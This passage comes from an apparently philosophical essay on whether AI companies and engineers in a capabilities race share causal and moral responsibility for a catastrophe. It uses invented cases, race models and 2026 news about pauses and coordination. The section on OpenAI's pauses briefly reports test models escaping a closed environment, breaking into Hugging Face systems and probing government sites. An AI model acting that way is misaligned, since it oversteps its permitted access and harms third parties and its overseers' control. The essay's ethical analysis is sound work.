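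Economists use "preemption" differently, to mean moving early to get ahead of a rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when the winner gains a large advantage, the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable. In its model, competitors deploy their systems early no matter how large the catastrophe they might all suffer. Preemption in this sense could explain why a company like Alder rushes, and so preempts Birch in the philosophers' sense.

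### Each entrant brings the date forward

In a third invented case, one company working alone would build a dangerous system in 60 months, and each additional company makes it arrive a month sooner. With ten companies, the system arrives in month 51. If any one of them had stayed out, it would have arrived in month 52. If each extra month of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, each additional company raises that chance by the same amount.

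In an AI race, every company affects both the date and the risk of a catastrophe, so we don't need Goldman's or Tuck's account to show that it contributed. Even if bringing forward a catastrophe that was coming anyway is not the same as causing it, a month's delay would matter a great deal to the people who lived through that month.

| Invented case | Counterfactual test | Goldman | Tuck |
|---|---|---|---|
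| **Shared pool, with five of seven units enough** | No company | All seven, if all had contributed before the catastrophe | The first five, if the order is fixed |
| **Alder finishes first, and rivals have no influence** | No company | Alder | Alder |
| **Alder finishes first, and skips tests only because of Birch** | Birch, through its competition | Alder, and Birch if competitive pressure can belong to a sufficient set | Alder, and Birch on the same condition |
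| **Each entrant brings the date forward** | Every company, for the date and the risk | Not needed | Not needed |

### What election rules settle in advance

Everyone in an election knows how many votes are enough to win, but nobody knows how much capability is enough to cause a catastrophe. This weakens the excuse that one company makes no difference. Suppose that seven companies each add one unit to a shared pool and think the threshold is equally likely to be five, six or seven units. Each company's unit is necessary only if the threshold is seven, so each has a 1 in 3 chance of being pivotal, far higher than a voter's chance in a national election. The 1 in 3 figure is invented, but with only seven companies, the chance of being pivotal is large unless they are nearly certain that the total will be well above the threshold.

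An AI race may not have a threshold. Enough votes guarantee an election result, but more capable AI might only make the result of a race more likely, with no amount of capability guaranteeing it. In that case, no set of companies would be sufficient for the result, so no company could belong to a sufficient set.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, describe a case in which this problem has a solution. They assume that the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so stopping removes any further risk. This is equivalent to supposing that a disaster strikes when the technology crosses a fixed but unknown threshold, which means that some level of capability was always enough to cause one. The solution doesn't carry over to their *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a system above the safety threshold keeps creating risk even while its developer pauses.

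Companies also differ in size, whereas Goldman assumes that votes have equal weight. Equal weights ensure that every vote for the winner belongs to some minimally sufficient set. Suppose that three companies contribute five, three and one units to a pool. If eight units are enough for a catastrophe, the smallest company is not a cause on Goldman's account, because its one unit never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. If six are enough, it is a cause, because it forms a minimally sufficient set with the largest company. If nine are needed, it is a cause because the catastrophe could not happen without it. Whether a small company is a cause can therefore depend on the threshold, which nobody knows.

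A voter casts one ballot, but a company can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither company would gain by changing only its own plan. When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. In pacing, the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then waits until either safety or the other company catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, both patterns are possible. Because a company's contribution to such a race is a series of choices, the company may have helped to cause a catastrophe in one year and worked against it in the next.

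Finally, one AI company's progress can make another hurry, whereas a secret ballot cannot prompt anyone else to vote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) A company's effect on the result therefore includes what it leads others to do, which counting units of research would leave out.

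### What one more company does to the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of this competition. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is *s*, the chance of a disaster is 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions have no direct effect on this chance, so the model resembles the case in which Alder finishes first.

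The number of teams, *n*, and their enmity, *e*, both affect how much safety the winner chooses. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Capability varies between 0 and μ, so raising μ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners.

In one version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. When μ is less than *en*, the chance of a disaster in equilibrium is

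1 − μ/(*en*)

If μ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four. A small cut in precautions raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut adds to the risk of disaster only if that team wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals.

An additional team can also make the race safer. In a second version, teams know their own capability but not their rivals'. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, adding a third team to a pair raises the chance of a disaster from about 56 to 62.5 per cent. If μ is 5, it lowers the chance from 3 to 1.6 per cent. Only teams with low capability take risks in this version, and such a team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

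The remaining version, in which every team knows everyone's capability, is the most relevant to a close race. The leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and *e* is 1, the leader is only 0.1 ahead, so its safety level is 0.1 and the chance of a disaster is 90 per cent. Removing the third team changes nothing, but removing the second puts the leader 0.6 ahead and lowers the chance to 40 per cent. The second team's presence therefore raises the chance of a disaster by 50 percentage points, although that team builds nothing.

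If the third team's capability were also 0.8, removing either rival would leave the chance at 90 per cent. Birch and Cedar put the same overdetermined pressure on Alder. In the model, therefore, competition can greatly increase the danger even though the withdrawal of one competitor may do nothing to reduce it.

In later models, competition also matters in other ways. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk. Above a certain market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

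In *Racing to Ruin*, a company continues development as long as the percentage this would add to its profits exceeds the chance of a disaster that would end them. For example, it continues if another month of work adds 3 per cent to profits and carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster. Here too, a company that never takes the lead can affect the result, because its progress can make further development more profitable for the leader. The leader of two companies therefore goes at least as far as a company on its own would, and may go further.

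Gan's model is closer to the case in which each entrant adds a little. Every company's research creates some danger, and a catastrophe at any one of them ends the race for all. The model's illustrative numbers start from an AI Futures Project scenario in which full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Three racing companies each put half their computing power into research and reach the end of the critical period in 18 months. If all three took one month longer, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 per cent.

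With two companies the chance is 53 per cent, with three it is 75 per cent, and with four or five it is 81 per cent. The fifth company does not raise the chance because the other four already put as much computing power into research as the model allows. Gan gets these figures by holding the total danger at any given speed constant, however many companies there are, which isolates the effect of competition. If each company instead brings its own fixed danger, the total risk rises with each company added, up to and including the fifth, even though the fifth adds no competitive pressure.

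Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three companies almost stops its research. The other two slow down too, but only from spending 50 per cent of their computing power on research to spending 35 per cent, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If all three almost stopped, it would fall to 6 per cent. One company's restraint thus lowers the risk about a quarter as much as a common rule would, which is far more than a single abstention achieves in a landslide. But if the prize for winning is smaller relative to what every survivor keeps, a slight slowdown by one company makes the others speed up.

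### How close the competitors are

If a company dropped out of the race, whether another would quickly replace it depends partly on how far ahead it was. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Later that month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it.

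Google was not far behind in October, when its Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called this the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. Which company leads can also depend on the task. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that an earlier OpenAI model set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

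Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. The gap varies by field, and Mantell and Stewart put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

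These figures probably understate the leaders' advantage because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden progress also makes pacing harder to sustain, because the longer rivals take to see a company's progress, the larger the lead it can build by breaking away before they respond. The figures also don't show how fast the followers would have moved with nobody ahead to learn from.

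Even so, the evidence fits the case of Alder, Birch and Cedar better than it fits the shared pool. The leading companies build separate systems, and at least one rival is close behind whichever company is ahead. If the leader had stopped, another company would probably have reached a similar level within weeks or months. Open-weight models create a partial pool, since others can build on them, but they arrive after the best closed models and don't include everything their developers know.

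The race models and the commercial pressure that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes give reason to think that the companies hasten each other's work. Close scores alone don't show this, because runners can be level without affecting each other's speed. The models shouldn't be taken too literally. In Armstrong and colleagues' version with full information, an exact tie would leave the winner with no precautions, whereas the report notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures. But a weaker effect in the same direction is plausible.

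If competition does have this effect, pre-emption explains only part of how the companies would cause a catastrophe. The company that builds a dangerous system first would be the most direct cause, and its rivals could also be causes because they made it hurry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all near the front, so if any one of them dropped out, the leader would still have a close competitor. Much of the pressure may therefore be overdetermined. Each company might still bring the date forward by a few weeks, as in the third invented case, and the counterfactual test is enough to account for that difference.

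## What the accounts imply for a company or researcher who could stay out

A company that stays in the race can defend itself in much the same way as the voter with the angry neighbour:

1. Somebody will build the dangerous system whether or not I take part.
2. People answer only for what they change.
3. So I do not answer for the dangerous system.

An engineer can use the same argument, since a company that loses one engineer can usually hire another. Many people in the industry accept something close to its first step. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development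 (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). But they concluded that somebody should be able to slow everyone down, rather than that nobody is answerable.

### "Someone else will build it"

Goldman and Tuck deny that people are responsible only for what they change. In the shared pool case, Goldman counts all seven companies as causes and Tuck counts the five that reached the threshold, although no single company changed the result. Sartorio can reject the same premise without calling any company a cause. On her view, the catastrophe happened because at least five companies contributed, and each company may be partly responsible for that fact. Brennan and Sayre-McCord would also reject the premise, since they hold people responsible for the risks they take even when nothing bad happens.

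The accounts take away only one of a company's defences. They don't prove that it deserves blame, because it may have had a good enough reason for joining the race.

Someone who keeps the counterfactual test can instead dispute the prediction that somebody else will build the system anyway. If Alder drops out, Birch may build an equally capable system a month later, but that month matters. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that safety research takes time, and that the amount of time still matters even if AI systems do most of the research. Birch may also test its system more or less carefully than Alder would have. So even if somebody will build a dangerous system, it may not be the one Alder would have built, on the same date and with the same precautions.

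One company's conduct can also change what its rivals do. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and he called on the rest of the industry to follow. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same access the same day. A promise like this is a much smaller step than dropping out, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that one company's actions never affect the others.

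### Being a cause and changing the result

Suppose the shared pool has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe, and the seven companies contribute in a random order. On Tuck's account, if a catastrophe happens, each company has a 5/7 chance of belonging to the set that caused it. Its overall chance of being a cause is therefore 5 per cent times 5/7, or about 3.6 per cent. On Goldman's account, the chance is the full 5 per cent if all seven have contributed by the time a catastrophe happens.

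Now suppose nobody knows exactly how much research is enough, and one company's withdrawal would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, from 5 per cent to 4.99 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the company's participation adds 800,000 expected deaths. So a small contribution isn't necessarily excusable on the counterfactual view. For a single engineer, a change of 1 in a billion may be more realistic, and even that comes to eight expected deaths.

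A company that takes part is about 360 times as likely to be a cause as to change the result, but this doesn't make the case against taking part 360 times as strong. Multiplying 3.6 per cent by 8 billion gives about 286 million expected deaths for each company, or 2 billion for all seven, but a 5 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people is only 400 million expected deaths. The total is five times too high because it counts every death once for each of the five companies that caused it. Tuck avoided the same mistake by denying that a vote has the whole value of the result it "represents". Taking part adds 800,000 expected deaths, and the 3.6 per cent is the chance that the company will later have to admit to being a cause.

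The smaller figure is also harder to estimate, since it has to include rivals' reactions. If a company thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that leaving would lower the risk by 1 in 10,000, and a 40 per cent chance that leaving would raise it by the same amount, the expected benefit of leaving falls to 160,000 lives. The company should also subtract any lives that its products would have saved. These corrections could reverse the answer, which is a reason to do the calculation rather than assume that it comes to zero.

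### An engineer whom the company can replace

Someone can lose an excuse for taking part without gaining a reason to leave. Suppose an engineer named Esther trains large models at Alder, and her work raises the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in a billion. If she resigns, there is a 90 per cent chance that Alder hires someone who does the same work equally well, and a 10 per cent chance that the post stays empty. Her resignation then saves 0.8 lives in expectation, rather than the eight it would save if the post were certain to stay empty.

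The coast guard case suggests that Esther should look for work that nobody else will do. Suppose Alder also has a safety research job that it cannot fill, in which she could lower the risk by another 1 in a billion. Taking that job would save 8.8 lives in expectation, eleven times as many as going home. Either move would end her contribution to Alder's capabilities, so Goldman's sufficient-set rule doesn't distinguish between them. His tug of war favours the safety job because it adds a pull in the other direction, but it would favour the job just as much if twenty other people were waiting to take it.

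Esther might do the most good by staying in her job, if she is more likely than her replacement to object to a reckless training run. But she is well paid, which gives her a motive to believe this whether or not it is true. Wanting not to be a cause could also lead someone in her position to choose wrongly, much as wanting to be a cause could lead the seventh guard to take the wrong boat.

But the guards were choosing whom to help, and Esther may be helping to kill people. Many would say that a member of a firing squad should refuse to shoot an innocent prisoner even if the others are certain to fire. Brennan and Sayre-McCord note that the distinction between killing and letting die depends on the everyday idea of agency, and this may be why being a cause seems to matter more for harms than for benefits. In a well-known 1973 example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, a chemist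 who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought that under a theory concerned only with results, George should accept, and that such a theory overlooks people's special responsibility for what they themselves do.

Esther's position is less clear than George's, because nobody at Alder is trying to make a weapon. She is taking part in something that will probably not kill anyone, and people accept jobs, such as driving lorries, that put strangers at some risk. But a 5 per cent chance of killing everybody is a far larger risk, and the people exposed to it have not agreed to it. She seems to have some reason to leave that doesn't depend on whether Alder can replace her. The strength of that reason depends on how dangerous the work is, so she has to consider the danger even if many others want her job.

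A resignation can also have effects that a replacement can't undo. Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, worked for three years on the stage of training in which models absorb vast amounts of data. According to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026), Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach, then left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts the audience for Coxon's posts at 100 million people. Anthropic could presumably replace Coxon, but the replacement would not have given that warning. Few engineers can expect so much attention, and resignations would get less of it as they became more common.

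Enough departures can also affect a company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the safety nonprofit Fathom, as arguing that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused some of its work that August. If he is right, researchers whom the company could replace individually still had some influence as a group.

### Joining in order to be the safer competitor

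The opposite worry is that the more careful developers will leave. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* recounts an objection from the writer Scott Alexander, who suggested that criticising AI companies would mostly discourage the careful ones, so reckless ones would develop advanced AI first. A company can use this argument to justify taking part.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". Anthropic acknowledges that it is developing a technology that it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history. But if powerful AI "is coming regardless", the company believes it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

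The safer-competitor argument starts from the same prediction as the excuse, but it requires the company to make a large difference, while the excuse depends on the company making none. A company that has no effect on the danger can't make the race safer, so nobody can consistently use both arguments about the same risk. The safer-competitor argument also doesn't change Goldman's verdict. If a catastrophe happens, a careful company whose research went into it is still a contributory cause, whatever its motives.

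Suppose that without a new competitor, a company called Alder will build a powerful AI system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Elm, a more careful company, is thinking of joining the race. It would have a 40 per cent chance of finishing first, and its system would carry a 10 per cent risk. If Elm's entry doesn't change Alder's precautions, it lowers the overall risk to 16 per cent (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20).

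But Alder may hurry when it sees a rival. If its risk rises to 30 per cent, the overall risk becomes 22 per cent, and everyone would have been safer without Elm. Elm's entry leaves the overall risk unchanged if Alder's risk rises to about 27 per cent. If Elm also cuts corners under pressure, raising its own risk to 15 per cent, its entry does more harm than good once Alder's risk exceeds about 23 per cent. The seventh coast guard's decision was easier because taking the small boat didn't make the other six row more carelessly.

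Elm also has to be right about being safer, and if three companies each enter the race believing that they are the most careful, at least two of them are mistaken. In August 2026, as OpenAI was announcing a pause, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. The episode suggests that outsiders will find it hard to tell which company is safer. It doesn't show which one was, since OpenAI had specific problems to deal with. Coxon, who had worked for both, didn't think either was safe enough.

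### Pulling in both directions

Elm does both safety and capability research, and Goldman's tug of war gives it a single score for the two. Suppose other companies supply 12 units of capability and 10 are enough for a catastrophe. Elm could add 2 units of capability, along with safety research that raises the threshold by 3.

| What Elm does | Elm's net pull towards catastrophe | Total capability | Threshold | Catastrophe |
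|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stays out** | 0 | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| **Does both kinds of research** | −1 | 14 | 13 | Yes |
| **Does only safety research** | −3 | 12 | 13 | No |

By this score, doing both is better than staying out. But once Elm has done its safety research, the other companies' 12 units no longer reach the threshold, and Elm's 2 units carry the total past it. Its capability work therefore passes even the counterfactual test, which is a good reason to criticise Elm for doing that work. This doesn't show that Elm should have stayed out, because the catastrophe would also have happened if Elm had never existed.

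Elm could reply that it can't do useful safety research without building advanced systems to study. This is probably partly true, but it justifies only as much capability research as the safety work needs. If Elm adds 5 units of capability to get the same 3 units of safety, its net pull is +2, and staying out looks better.

Even then, the score leaves out what others would do if Elm stayed out. If Alder would hire Elm's staff and add 3 units of capability, Elm's +2 is less dangerous than Alder's +3. Goldman didn't need to allow for this, because one person's decision not to vote doesn't usually cause anyone else to cast an extra vote.

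### Whether blame shrinks as companies join

If seven companies share the blame for a catastrophe equally, each bears a seventh, and an eighth company would reduce each share to an eighth. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility also falls as more companies contribute. If a catastrophe requires five contributors and exactly five companies contribute, each has a degree of 1. If seven contribute, two others would have to stay out before any one company became pivotal, so the degree is 1/3. With ten contributors, it is 1/6.

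One problem with dividing the risk equally is that a new company can make the race more dangerous while lowering each rival's share. In Gan's illustrative figures, the chance of a catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies and 75 per cent with three. The third company therefore adds 22 percentage points to the total risk but reduces each rival's share from 26.5 points to 25. Ridge noticed a similar problem with robbers who recruit accomplices.

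Ridge would divide blame among voters because most of them are at worst negligent, but the heads of AI companies are harder to describe that way. According to Berkowitz, Amodei worried in the essay that called for a slowdown that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Someone who knows about a danger and carries on is more than careless, even if they don't intend the harm. Lawyers call it recklessness when someone knowingly takes an unjustified risk, and the safer-competitor argument is meant to show that the risk is justified. If that argument fails for a particular company, the number of its rivals seems a poor reason to blame its leaders less. A junior engineer who knows little about the company's plans has a better claim to a small share of the blame.

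### A race that ends well

If there is no catastrophe, nobody can be a cause of one. On Goldman's account, companies whose research led to a good result are contributory causes of it, and they deserve some credit if they acted for the right reason. Tuck's account implies the same for companies in the set that produced the result. If Esther went home, she gets no credit for the result on either account.

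Goldman's argument that voting is better whoever wins does not carry over, because a company that builds more capable AI earns credit if the race ends well and blame if it ends badly, and it has to choose before knowing which. With a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the expected blame for joining exceeds the expected credit if the blame for a catastrophe weighs more than 19 times as much as the credit for success, and it plausibly weighs far more than that.

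A good outcome doesn't settle whether the companies acted well, either. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still endangered others on the road. What Brennan and Sayre-McCord say about the risk taken by someone who votes for a bad candidate also applies to AI companies, even though the companies have different aims.

A good outcome is also weak evidence that the danger was small. Suppose people think beforehand that the risk is equally likely to be 5 per cent or 50 per cent. If the race then ends well, they should raise their confidence in the lower figure only from 50 to about 66 per cent, because even a race with a 50 per cent risk ends well half the time.

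### Pausing alone

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 in response to its own safety problems, but it did not withdraw from the race either time. During testing, its models had escaped from a closed environment and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also found early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that company policy required a pause at that level.

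OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the company's latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold afterwards, while smaller training runs continued. A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The immediate reason was that agents had probed government sites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

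In Goldman's terms, OpenAI pulled a little less hard towards more capable AI for a few weeks and, by improving its security, pulled harder the other way. On a counterfactual account, the value of the pauses depends partly on whether rivals relaxed or used the time to catch up. The pauses are evidence against the strongest form of the claim that no company can slow down by itself, since OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research" without waiting for anyone else. They are much weaker evidence about whether a company could sustain a year-long pause because of dangers that its competitors were creating.

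### Slowing down together

In the earlier pool of seven companies, five units are enough to cause the catastrophe. If one company withdraws, six units remain and the catastrophe still happens, but if three withdraw, only four remain and it does not. If an agreement among three companies to withdraw takes effect only when all three sign, each signature is pivotal. Even someone who accepts the counterfactual test and thinks that withdrawing alone is pointless should therefore see a strong reason to sign.

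Goldman would say that a company that withdraws alone no longer helps to cause the catastrophe, which has some value, but does not prevent it. If enough companies withdraw together, each helps to prevent it, even if four withdraw when three would have been enough. Tuck's advice to voters fits this case especially well, since a company considering restraint can also ask whether enough others are likely to join.

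For Sartorio, the important fact would be that fewer than three companies held back. A company is partly responsible for that if enough of the others were willing to hold back too. If the others would have refused whatever the company did, its position is more like Ann's when the other button is stuck.

Whether an agreement would last depends on what the companies want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, every company would be tempted to break the agreement, and somebody would have to monitor and enforce it. But if each company would rather slow down when the others do, as their leaders' public statements suggest, they mainly need assurance that the others will slow down too. Berkowitz points out that with so much money at stake, it can be hard to imagine companies restraining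 themselves, especially when they are unsure of their competitors.

An agreement between companies to slow down also faces a legal obstacle. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement of this kind. According to Huamani's Associated Press report, the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down for safety, but not to a company slowing its own work for that reason. They call such an agreement a "shortcut" that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They also argue that it would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

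The plaintiffs thus accept restraint by one company but oppose joint restraint, although in the pool only joint restraint prevents anything. Their concern is still reasonable, because an agreement among the leading companies to go slower could also protect those companies from competition. It is less clear that the companies made such an agreement. The complaint relies largely on the public support that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave on 12 September to Amodei's call for a slowdown, but they could support the proposal without promising their rivals to carry it out.

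Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman saw no need to wait for a waiver before starting work, and that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. In its October *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI proposes combining collective action among the companies with government measures, and promises concrete proposals for pacing "soon".

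Unlike Ann and Ben, AI companies have had time to talk, so they have less excuse for failing to act together, except where the law prevents them from coordinating. A company that asks for permission to coordinate and doesn't get it has a better defence than Ann, who never tried to press the button. The defence is weaker if the company could have slowed down without an agreement.
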